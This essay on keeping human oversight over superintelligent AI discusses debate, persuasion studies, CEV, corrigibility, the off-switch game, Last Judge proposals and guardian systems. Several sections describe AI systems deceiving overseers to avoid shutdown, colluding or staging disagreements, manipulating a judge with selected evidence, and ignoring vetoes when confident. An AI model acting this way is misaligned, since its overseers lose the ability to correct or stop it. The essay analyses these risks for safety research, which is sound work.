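More encouragingly, stronger judges did better on the main set of debate questions, while stronger debaters were no better at winning judges over. If this continued, oversight could keep up as long as judges improved too. But human judges don't get more intelligent with each generation of AI, so they would depend on the AIs lower in the chain. The estimates also come from fitting simple curves to games played by models that are weak by the standards of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what would happen with a superintelligence.

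### When persuasion favours the truth

AI systems are already more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was over three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a one-pound bonus to charity.

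The advantage seems to come mainly from how much the AI wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments with similar results, in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the person.

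Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were almost completely unable to tell when an AI or a human was making things up. Most of the persuasive effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but that would help little if someone had built the factory in the meantime.

These people heard from only one persuader, so the results don't show what would happen if an equally able AI could reply. Carro and colleagues' debate and consultancy results suggest that an opponent helps. But an opponent would struggle to answer every false claim, because a one-sentence claim can take a page to refute. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, and about 12 when limited to human length and speed.

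The rules of a debate can reduce this problem. Irving and colleagues propose keeping statements short and letting a debater win by exposing a single false or misleading claim, even if the opponent has made many others. If the judge follows this rule, each extra false claim gives a dishonest debater another way to lose. But the judge has to follow it strictly, and people may keep believing an emotionally powerful point after learning that the same speaker misled them about something else.

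Persuasion is most likely to favour the truth when the judge can expose a false claim with a test they can carry out themselves, such as running a program or looking up a document. It is least likely to do so when the judge already believes the falsehood, or when the truth depends on ideas the judge doesn't have. Irving and colleagues warn that the debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Two superintelligences of similar ability might meet that condition, but each might know ways to influence people that neither the judge nor the debate's designers had thought of.

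### What a disagreement tells people

An AI's objection, or its silence, is informative only if the AI would have acted differently had the facts been different. Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that the factory is safe, and an honest critic would object to 90 per cent of dangerous designs and 10 per cent of safe ones. If they know the critic is honest and it doesn't object, they can be 90 per cent confident that the factory is safe. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that the critic is colluding with the designer and would stay silent whatever the design, their confidence should be only about 72 per cent. If they know it is colluding, their confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

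Colluding systems could also stage a disagreement. They might argue over two designs for the factory, either of which would let them make a weapon. The officials could correctly judge which design would produce vaccines more cheaply and still approve a dangerous factory. Even honest debaters might share a false belief, so the judge should be able to reject both answers.

In most debate experiments, researchers assign each AI a side. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead uses questions on which two strong models already disagree, and has them work together to find the truth. This could suit two aligned superintelligences with different information, but it would be a poor way to expose a dishonest one, which could steer the other towards a false answer or agree with it on a lie.

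Even a sincere disagreement may not help if people can't check any part of it. In the argument about the constitution, one AI might say that the courts will stay independent and the other that they won't, but that is still a forecast, only a narrower one. If one AI tells a plausible story that ends in freedom, the other can tell an equally plausible one that ends in dictatorship. Irving and colleagues point out that an honest debater could use the second story to show that such stories can't settle the question, while a dishonest one could use it to discredit a good forecast.

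The right verdict may then be that nobody knows, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who shows this. That verdict can still be useful. If neither AI can prove its case, the country could try the constitution in one province, or adopt it for five years and then vote again. People could then judge it partly by its results instead of relying only on a fifty-year forecast.

### Acting on a verdict

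Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training AI. The judge's verdict takes effect automatically in training because the developer adjusts the models to win more often, so if honest arguments win, the models should become more honest. Superintelligences that were already active and controlled their own computers would not have to accept a verdict.

Even if officials correctly decided that the vaccine factory was dangerous, they would still have to stop it, which they could do if they controlled the building site, the power supply or the money. If the rival's own robots were doing the work, the officials might have to ask the accusing AI for help, which would give it more power over both its rival and them. An AI that expected to gain power this way would have a reason to make false accusations. A debate that took a week would also be useless if the factory could be running in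 three days, unless the officials could halt the work while they listened.

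## When a superintelligence's choice looks horrific

Suppose a superintelligence that has served a country well for years asks permission to infect every child on Earth with a virus it has designed. It claims that people can't yet understand why, but would thank it if they did. Most parents would be horrified and refuse at once. They would probably be right, though not certainly, because several very different motives could lead to the same request.

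### Four explanations for one proposal

The system may be misaligned. The virus might make people docile, for example, so that nobody would resist when the system took over the power stations.

The superintelligence might instead know facts that people lack. If parents learned that a disease was about to spread and kill half of all children, and that the virus gave immunity to it, most would want their children infected with the virus. Learning this would change their beliefs about the danger without changing their values.

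The system might also be following values that people would hold after reflection but don't hold now. Perhaps the virus would weaken the tendency to hate outsiders. Many parents today would call that an assault on their children's minds, but after years of thought and argument they might decide that leaving children with the tendency was worse.

The system could also follow a moral view that people would reject however long they thought about it. For example, it might believe that only pleasure matters, and want everyone to be blissful but incapable of love or ambition. Such a system also counts as misaligned, since people would never endorse its goals. But it might be completely honest about its reasons, and learning more facts would not change its mind.

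| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The system wants something unrelated to people's good | The virus has effects the system didn't mention, or the plan gives it power that its stated purpose doesn't require |
| It knows facts people lack | Laboratories that don't rely on the system find the disease and confirm the immunity |
| It follows values people would hold after reflection | People who start with different views, know the facts and have time to think come to agree with it |
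| It follows a moral view people would always reject | Its facts are correct and its reasons are consistent, but the same people still refuse |

People could also ask for a milder plan. A system that only wanted to protect children from a disease should be willing to start with volunteers, unless it could show that the delay would be fatal. If it insisted on infecting everyone in secret, its stated motive would be much harder to believe. But a misaligned system might also accept the milder plan and wait for a better opportunity.

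Evidence about what people would endorse on reflection is the hardest to trust. AI is already so persuasive that a superintelligence might be able to convince a group of thoughtful people of almost any view. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they reached it without talking to the system, but then they might never encounter the ideas that would have changed their minds.

### What people would want if they knew more

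*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known attempt to define what people would want after reflection. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The system would predict these wishes and act on those that most people strongly shared.

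In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would obey his request without helping him. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. A system that could detect all this would predict that Fred would be horrified by the murder if he felt less hatred, so it would not count the murder as something he truly wants.

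The prediction becomes less trustworthy as it moves further from what people want now. Yudkowsky calls this gap distance, and measures it by how hard the result would be to explain to the present person. He therefore gives distant future selves more power to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's improved wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young system should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

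Predicted wishes might also conflict. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, suggests that the system should leave matters alone where people would still disagree. For example, nearly everyone might agree that an AI shouldn't turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. It also describes CEV as far too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI, and says that AI should carry out limited tasks instead.

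CEV could still produce a result that is terrible for some people. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 per cent of humanity were selfish even after reflection, they might vote to take away the influence of the other 20 per cent. He left this possibility open because he didn't trust himself or any other programmer to write a list of rights that would bind humanity for ever. The virus could therefore match what most people would want after reflection, and a minority could still have good reason to be horrified by it.

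### Why a good future might look terrible

Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Some would have been glad that slavery had ended. But even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led to that. He concludes that something about a good distant future is certain to horrify people today. Later generations might regard caging chimpanzees, or even sending children to school, as a crime.

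If people had to approve the whole future in advance, their present prejudices would limit it forever. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and telling it to bring about as many glorious deaths in battle as possible. Fixing that goal would have prevented all later moral progress.

The comparison with 1800 doesn't show that people have to accept a horrifying change all at once, though. Americans reached the world of 2000 over several generations, and at each step they could argue, vote and sometimes turn back. A superintelligence could offer its changes gradually too. If it chose not to, it would be partly to blame for the shock.

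Yudkowsky also guessed that a system following CEV would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning. He feared that they would stop developing their own philosophies and ask the system what to think. But if the system did not show its reasoning, people would lose some of the best evidence about which explanation was true. He did consider having a "Last Judge" look at the outcome in advance and refuse it if necessary.

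### Aliens with different ideas of good

Reflection may not lead everyone to the same moral conclusions. In the story *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines humans meeting two alien species whose morals differ from theirs and from each other's. The first, the Babyeaters, have around a hundred children each and eat nearly all of them. The children can think and talk, and they scream as they die.

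*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening chapter, explains how this came about. The aliens' ancestors couldn't feed all their young, so their tribes ate most of them and punished any parent who secretly spared a child. Over time their ideas of honour, friendship and loyalty grew out of this practice, and their word for "good" came to mean eating children. They later learned to have only one child each, but chose not to. One member of the human crew asks whether humans could convince the aliens that they are wrong, and another doubts it.

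The Babyeaters aren't missing any obvious fact, so more knowledge might leave their values unchanged. If a superintelligence had values like theirs, it could be honest, well informed and thoughtful, and still want something monstrous. Philosophers disagree about whether any human moral disputes would also persist if everyone knew all the relevant facts. Some disputes, such as whether it is wrong to boil lobsters alive, shrink once people learn more. But philosophers have argued for centuries about whether it can be right to harm one innocent person to save several others, and still disagree.

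The second species, the Super Happy People, have abolished suffering and think of human pain much as humans think of baby-eating. They propose that all three species change. Humans would give up pain and start eating babies that can't think or feel, while the Super Happy People would take on some of the others' values. Readers of the chapter *Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* disagreed about the offer. One could not think of a better solution, while another thought it absurd to ask humans to destroy their own identity. A third suggested letting humans switch pain back on if they chose.

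People who accepted the offer would probably be glad afterwards, but their gladness would prove little because the change itself would have produced it. A virus that made everyone blissful would also make everyone approve of it. So people's approval after a change counts only if they reach it by a route they could accept beforehand, such as learning facts or hearing arguments from several sides.

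The story's human society has also legalised non-consensual sex, a custom meant to shock readers. One reader of *Interlude with the Confessor (4/8)* called the example problematic, because many practices that offended past generations involved giving people more rights. Interracial marriage let couples live as they chose, but legalising rape would remove a protection from its victims. This suggests, as a rough test, that a superintelligence's plan deserves more suspicion if it horrifies people because of what it would do to someone who hasn't agreed.

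### Humans in the service of ants

Reflection may not help at all if the gap in understanding is large enough. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem by asking how ants could have made humans serve them. He describes several versions of this arrangement through invented memoirs of humans who work for ants.

In one memoir, humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals next to ant colonies and spear them. Some anteaters eat many ants first. The ants would be better off with no humans at all, but no explanation could make them understand what an anteater farm is.

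In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, which rules out anteater farms. When a deadly fungus appears, the humans lead infected ants away from the colonies. They know how to do much more, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal because no ant could understand one, and many colonies die.

An anteater farm and an antifungal would be equally mysterious to an ant. If ants could forbid everything they didn't understand, they would prevent the farm but also the antifungal, while trusting humans completely would allow both. People might face the same choice with the virus if they could understand neither its purpose nor the evidence for it.

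A third memoir describes a council that tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, though its members disagree. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature. This is a serious problem for CEV if people would have to change just as much to understand a superintelligence's options.

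But people have language and science, and can often understand an idea in part. A doctor doesn't need to follow every chemical reaction to see that more patients survive with a drug than without it. Conitzer considers the possibility that humans could, with enough help, learn to understand everything important an AI does, but he sees no reason to be confident of it.

### The case for deferring

People have often been horrified by things that were harmless or good. In Gallup polls, 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. A superintelligence that rightly defended such marriages in 1958 would have seemed depraved to many people.

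Experts have also judged questions of fact better than the public. During a smallpox epidemic in Boston in 1721, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston deliberately infected healthy people with material from smallpox sores. He got the idea from the minister Cotton Mather, who had learned of the practice from Onesimus, a West African man he enslaved. Many townspeople were appalled, and someone threw a bomb into Mather's house. About 2 per cent of the people Boylston infected died, compared with about 14 per cent of those who caught the disease in the usual way.

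Philosophers debate whether anyone should defer to another person on a moral question. Trusting a doctor about a drug seems normal, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong merely because a friend said so. The philosopher David Enoch argues that moral deference can be right. If a person might wrong others by acting on her own judgement, and someone else is more likely to judge correctly, she shouldn't put them at greater risk just to make the decision herself. If a superintelligence were a better moral judge than people, this argument would also support deferring to it.

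The argument is strongest if some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Conitzer notes that people might then feel more comfortable relying on a superintelligence, since it would be more likely than they are to discover those truths. But he also asks whether people would accept the result if the right thing to do were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Someone who answers no has to believe either that no such moral truth could exist or that people may sometimes refuse to act on one.

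### The case against deferring

The people of Boston could count the deaths. Someone who defers to an expert on facts can usually check afterwards whether the expert was right, so experts build up a record. A superintelligence could build up a similar record in medicine or engineering, but people could learn little about its values from that record, because a misaligned system could also be an excellent doctor.

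A claim to deeper insight isn't much evidence either, because aligned and misaligned systems would both say that people would agree if they understood. The claim is informative only if it comes with something a misaligned system would struggle to fake, such as a prediction that people can test.

Horror at a plan can be evidence that the plan is wrong. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. If they are usually equally accurate and one gets 43 dollars while the other gets 45, both should become less sure. But if one gets a share larger than the whole bill, the other can reasonably conclude that this answer is wrong, even without finding the mistake. Some moral beliefs may be secure enough for us to reject arguments against them in the same way. If a clever argument concludes that torturing children for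 fun is good, it is more likely that the argument contains an error than that the conclusion is true.

Many slave owners were certain they were right, so strong feeling isn't enough to make a belief secure. What the feeling depends on matters more. Disgust at interracial marriage depended largely on false beliefs about Black people, and it often faded as people got to know such couples. Horror at the torture of children doesn't fade when people learn more about the children. If people's horror at a superintelligence's plan survived everything they could learn about the plan, they would have much more reason to trust that horror.

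Deference can also weaken people's ability to judge. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that a good person needs to understand why an action is right, and that taking someone's word for it does not give them that understanding. The couple who give up meat on a friend's advice, for example, may not know what to think about fish. A society that deferred to a superintelligence for fifty years might be unable to notice if the system's advice began to go wrong.

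People may also have a right to make their own mistakes. In most countries, an adult can refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, even if every doctor thinks she is wrong. Yudkowsky applies a similar rule to dealings between humans. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision is final, and nobody should claim to be carrying out his deeper wishes against his protests. Yudkowsky thinks even CEV would have no moral authority, so people who disagreed with it would have no duty to change their minds.

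But a right to run one's own life doesn't include a right to run other people's. White Americans in 1800 couldn't justify slavery by saying the country had a right to decide its own future, because enslaved people had no say in the decision. So the case for refusing a superintelligence is strong when it would change people's minds or bodies without their consent, but weaker when it would stop some people from harming others. The virus falls partly between these cases, since parents would be deciding for their children.

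### How much a horrific proposal should change people's minds

Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that the superintelligence is misaligned. They also think a misaligned system has a 20 per cent chance of proposing something as horrific as the virus, and an aligned one a 1 per cent chance. These numbers are invented. For simplicity, assume that a misaligned system's plan is always bad and an aligned system's plan is always good.

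Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be misaligned, and 20 of those would make a horrific proposal. The other 900 would be aligned, and 9 of them would make one. So 20 of the 29 horrific proposals would come from misaligned systems, and the probability that this system is misaligned rises from 10 per cent to 69 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how often an aligned system would horrify people, which might be quite often if Yudkowsky is right about the future. Raising this rate from 0.01 to 0.05 would lower the probability of misalignment from 69 to 31 per cent. That probability would also fall if misaligned systems made fewer horrific proposals because they had learned to hide their worst plans. People would then have less reason to be alarmed by a shocking plan or reassured by a pleasant one.

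Even a fairly small chance of misalignment could be too high to justify releasing the virus. If a bad virus would do a hundred times as much harm as a good one would do good, release would be worthwhile only if the chance that the virus was bad was below about 1 per cent. Waiting for more evidence would usually be better, unless the disease was already spreading.

### What agreement among superintelligences would show

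People might ask a second superintelligence for its opinion. Suppose it endorses 90 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones, and its errors are independent of the first system's. If it endorses the virus, about 8 of the 9 good proposals and 6 of the 20 bad ones remain, so the probability that the first system is misaligned falls from 69 to 43 per cent. If it objects, the probability rises to 94 per cent.

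If the second system shares the first one's flaws and is just as likely to endorse a bad plan as a good one, the probability stays at 69 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability that the first system is misaligned |
|---|---|
| Before the proposal | 10% |
| After the horrific proposal | 69% |
| One independent system endorses it | 43% |
| One system with the same flaws endorses it | 69% |
| Five independent systems endorse it | 0.9% |
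| Five systems endorse it, but if the plan is bad there is a 10% chance that all five share the first system's flaws | 19% |

In the last case, even a thousand more endorsements of the same kind could not lower the probability below about 18 per cent. People would learn more by mixing real proposals with ones they already knew to be harmful and seeing whether the systems objected, though a superintelligence might recognise the test.

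Agreement is easiest to interpret when it concerns facts. If five systems with different designs and separate data all predicted that the disease would appear in a particular city next month, and it did, people would have good reason to believe the systems' other claims about the disease. That would support the idea that the first system had information people lacked, but it wouldn't rule out a virus that stopped the disease and also made people docile.

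Agreement about values is much weaker evidence. If someone had trained ten superintelligences on the books available in Europe in 1700, all ten might have approved of slavery. Today's systems could likewise share prejudices that nobody has noticed yet. They might also share interests that people don't. If every superintelligence agreed that AIs should own most of the world's resources, their agreement would be unsurprising, because they would all benefit. Agreement on something that reduced their power would be stronger evidence, although they could still be colluding to win people's trust.

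If systems with different values and no common interest reached the same moral conclusion by separate routes, people would have a reason to reconsider their horror. The conclusion might be true, or at least one that people would accept after reflection. But even if every superintelligence was right that the virus would be good for children, it wouldn't follow that any of them should be allowed to infect a child whose parents had refused.

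## Powers humans could keep after activation

Parents who refuse the virus need some way to enforce their refusal. The Soviet constitution of 1936 gave every republic the right to leave the union, but for half a century none could safely use it. A law that gave people the final say over a superintelligence could likewise give them no real power.

### What could enforce a veto

A human veto could be effective for any of three reasons. The superintelligence might be inclined to accept it. Another superintelligence might enforce it on people's behalf. Or people might have made choices before activation that still limit what the system can do, such as keeping control of its power supply or building laboratories that open only with keys that people hold.

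Suppose a treaty bars AIs from releasing new organisms without the approval of a council of a hundred people. The treaty works if the superintelligence wants to obey the council, even if the system runs every laboratory. Otherwise, it works only while a guardian or a physical barrier prevents unapproved releases. Without such a safeguard, the system could learn people's views from the council's vote and still ignore them.

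### Why a system might resist correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Such a system should let people change it or switch it off, ideally help them do so, and not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and ensure that any new system it builds is corrigible. The rule against manipulation is essential because a system could leave its off switch alone but talk everyone out of pressing it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) likewise requires a corrigible system to follow instructions without inappropriately influencing the person who gives them.

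Suppose developers tell an AI to maximise a factory's output, and later realise they should have mentioned the workers' safety. Changing the goal would reduce output, so the change is a mistake judged by the AI's current goal. The AI may understand what the developers meant, but its goal is still output. It might pretend to care about safety until nobody could correct it.

An obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down when somebody presses a button. Soares and colleagues prove that a badly chosen reward creates new problems. In a hypothetical example, a system gets a reward of 10 for finishing its work, but people have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button first. The system can falsely reassure them, which lowers that chance to 10 per cent, or frighten them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either trick takes effort and reduces the reward for finishing the work to 8.

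| Reward for shutting down | Expected value of leaving people alone | Of reassuring them | Of frightening them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 15 | 9.2 | 18.8 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the system deceives people to keep running, and if it is too high, the system might do something alarming to make them press the button. With a reward of 10, the system does best by leaving people alone, and the less effort the tricks take, the closer the reward has to be to 10. But a system that gains nothing either way from the button being pressed also has no reason to repair a broken button or to put one in the next system it builds. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

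They also doubt that developers could solve the problem by penalising deception. The system would still gain from misleading people, so it would look for forms of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compare this to trying to fix a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element.

### The off-switch game

A system that isn't sure what people want may have a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever is best for a particular person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide. If she always judges correctly, she stops the robot only when the action would be bad for her, so letting her decide can only help the robot get what it wants.

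Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 0.8 chance of being worth 10 to its human overseer and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to her and she judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring to her is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. This is more than the 4 from acting without her only if e is less than one third. A robot that estimates e to be higher than that would act without her.

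The robot also becomes less willing to defer as it becomes more confident. The next table keeps the same values for good and bad actions and changes only the robot's confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Robot defers if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
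| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

This is discouraging for oversight of a superintelligence, which would probably be more confident than today's systems and have more reason to think people were mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. A superintelligence might consider all humans as poor at judging its actions as the toddler is at judging the car's driving.

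Developers could make the system less confident about what people want, but too much uncertainty also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the system can choose from, and a superintelligence would have a great many.

The game also assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure whether opiates or stimulants would produce more of it. The AI would learn from people which drug worked better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

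Even a system that wants what people want might not defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it could disable its off switch, learn about people's wishes in some other way, and only then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a system with a mistaken picture of human values or rationality can also resist correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that even an aligned system may resist shutdown if it knows things people don't. For example, a superintelligence that had detected an approaching epidemic might not let people switch it off if they couldn't see the evidence.

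### A person who is horrified by a good plan

The calculation with e assumes that a person is as likely to block a good plan as to allow a bad one, but a horrified person blocks many good plans and rarely allows a bad one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of human error, so the game can cover this case too.

If she vetoes every plan that horrifies her, deferring is worth 0 to the system, while acting is still worth 4. If she instead blocks every bad plan but approves some of the good ones, deferring is worth 8 times the share of good plans she approves, so the system defers only if she approves more than half of them. The system therefore has a reason to ignore her when people would most want her veto to hold.

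The system might take her horror as evidence that it was wrong. If her reaction lowered its confidence in the plan from 80 to 60 per cent, acting would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and it would drop the plan. But a superintelligence could probably predict her reaction before it asked. Its 80 per cent estimate would then already account for her horror, so seeing it would not change the estimate.

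A reliable veto therefore requires a system that accepts correction even when it is convinced the correction is a mistake. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proves that a small set of ranked goals can guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game. No success at a lower goal can make up for a failure at a higher one. If keeping the off switch working ranked above curing disease, the system would not disable the switch even to cure every disease on Earth.

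The proof describes how a system with these goals would behave, but developers still have to train a superintelligence that has them. Such a system would also obey the horrified parents if the virus really was the only way to save half of all children, so people who want a reliable veto have to accept that they will sometimes use it wrongly.

### The Last Judge

In his 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky considered giving one person a veto over the whole future. The programmers would choose this Last Judge for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The system would show the judge the outcome it expected to bring about, and the judge could approve or reject it but not ask for changes. Yudkowsky would allow an off switch but no controls for steering the outcome, because programmers who adjusted humanity's future to suit themselves would be taking over the world.

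Programmers could still steer by vetoing outcomes until they got a future they liked. Yudkowsky therefore suggested about three attempts, and thought that anyone who wanted sixteen should be very reluctant to go on. Repeated attempts also make a fatal mistake more likely. If a flaw in the method makes every proposed outcome terrible, and the judge has a 5 per cent chance of approving each one, the chance of approving at least one is 14 per cent in three attempts and 56 per cent in sixteen.

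The Last Judge would have to decide before the system began to reshape the world. Yudkowsky thought the programmers would at some point have to set the system irrevocably in motion, after which they would have no special role. His proposal therefore provides a final safeguard before full activation but gives nobody the power to stop the system afterward. It also requires a system that can predict humanity's future but can't yet act on the world in any other way.

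That system could mislead the judge, who would see only a tiny part of a future containing perhaps trillions of lives. If the system chose the scenes, it could leave out the worst ones without showing anything false. The judge could ask to see a random sample, but would have to trust the system to draw it.

An honest preview could also lead to the wrong decision. Yudkowsky imagines a future that gives every infant whatever that infant alone would want. Babies don't yet want to become adults, so some might never grow into anything their parents would recognise as human. The judge would see the grieving parents, read a wise philosophical defence of what had happened to their children, and have to decide whether to shut the system down. Yudkowsky admits he would get some such decisions wrong.

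*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that the judge might approve something terrible even if the off switch works. In the version it discusses, the judge is meant to be a computed, improved version of a man called Steve, but a mistaken assumption about human minds produces a mind that isn't based on a human. This mind realises what it is and feels it has no right to overrule a plan that humans started, so it approves a disastrous one. The real Steve doesn't stop the plan either, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with it.

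An ordinary person as judge would avoid that problem but would be easier to fool. The essay also points out that developers might disable any judge who kept refusing, especially if they feared a rival was about to launch something worse. It compares a Last Judge to a seat belt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes every crash safe.

### Delays and domains closed to AI

People could also require a delay before any irreversible action. This would give them time to test parts of a plan without having to understand all of it at once. Suppose one in five plans is harmful, each harmful plan has a value of −20, and a month's delay would let people discover and stop half of the harmful ones. The delay would prevent an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 per plan, so it is worthwhile if waiting loses less value than that.

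The month would help the system too. At its speed of thought, it would have the equivalent of years to prepare its arguments. It might also create an emergency that seemed to justify skipping the delay, or divide an irreversible plan into steps that each looked reversible. For example, it could buy land, hire workers and build pumps, and people might not realise the pumps were meant to drain a sea until thousands of jobs depended on the project.

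A delay is most reliable if it depends on equipment the system doesn't control. Before activation, people could build virus-making machines that wouldn't release anything until thirty days after two officials turned their keys. This would stop a system that had no other way to make a virus, but not one that could build its own machine.

People could bar AI from making some decisions altogether. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Countries might reserve other decisions for humans, such as verdicts in criminal trials, how elections are run, and permanent changes to human bodies or minds.

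A closed domain does little good if the people in it just approve what AI recommends. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) mentions that some American federal judges have already used AI to research cases and draft opinions, and that a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. A judge might sign every ruling herself but depend on a superintelligence to understand the evidence. Keeping AI out of such decisions would require people who still practised the skills and had sources of information that the system hadn't selected. That would be expensive, and people would be tempted to cut the funding as AI advice improved.

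### A duty to obey human law

Infecting children without their parents' consent is a crime almost everywhere, so a superintelligence that strictly obeyed the law would not release the virus in secret. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI systems to serve their owners only within the law. They are mainly concerned with systems about as capable as human experts. They fear that a government could replace its officials with "AI henchmen" that would carry out illegal orders many human officials would refuse.

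Earlier proposals for law-following machines usually required programmers to translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems can now read and reason about ordinary legal texts. Existing law also has advantages as a standard of behaviour, because developers don't have to invent it and people in a democracy can change it.

Courts punish people who break the law, but a superintelligence might be too powerful to punish, which is also a problem for the rules against collusion. Kolt adds that even if an AI could be punished, nobody knows whether penalties such as confiscating its assets or destroying it would deter it. The alternative is a system that respects the law for its own sake, like a driver who stops at a red light on an empty road. A superintelligence that cared only about penalties might break the law whenever it was sure nobody would know.

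A system could also obey every law and still cause great harm. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier's example of an AI that is given all the world's financial information and laws and told to make as much money as possible legally. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, some too complicated for people ever to notice. Laws written for humans also depend on human limits. A few thousand people can each legally buy a bag of wheat without doing harm, but an AI making a billion small purchases in an hour might cause a famine.

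The hardest problem is that AI may write the law it is supposed to obey. Kolt worries that an AI could draft loose rules for its own financial dealings, or produce new rules faster than people could learn them. The systems that draft laws and those that judge cases might also run on the same few models and share their biases. A duty to obey human law would then protect people only if they kept real control over how the law changed. At a minimum, they could require a human vote on any change to the laws that limit AI, after enough time to debate it in terms they understood.

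### A guardian that enforces human vetoes

A guardian superintelligence could stop others from ignoring these limits. It might not need good judgement about everything people value, because its job could be limited to blocking any action that an authorised human body had refused. If parliament voted against the virus, for example, the guardian would stop other systems from making it but would have no say in what happened next.

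A guardian with a narrower job is easier to design but may be no less powerful. If it can stop every other system, it has a decisive strategic advantage, and the outcome is already unipolar. A weaker guardian might lose to the systems it is supposed to stop, or accept a bribe from them. Any guardian would also have to recognise a genuine human decision. If it found that another system had deceived half of parliament before a vote, it would have to enforce the fraudulent result or decide for itself what parliament really wanted.

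Somebody has to check the guardian too. A second guardian could watch the first, but then people would have to trust the second. They could instead let several guardians check one another and require a certain number to agree. Suppose there are three guardians, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, and a corrupt guardian always does the opposite of what people ask.

| Rule for blocking an action | Chance that corrupt guardians let a forbidden action through | Chance that they can block an approved action |
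|---|---|---|
| Any one guardian can block | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.1% |

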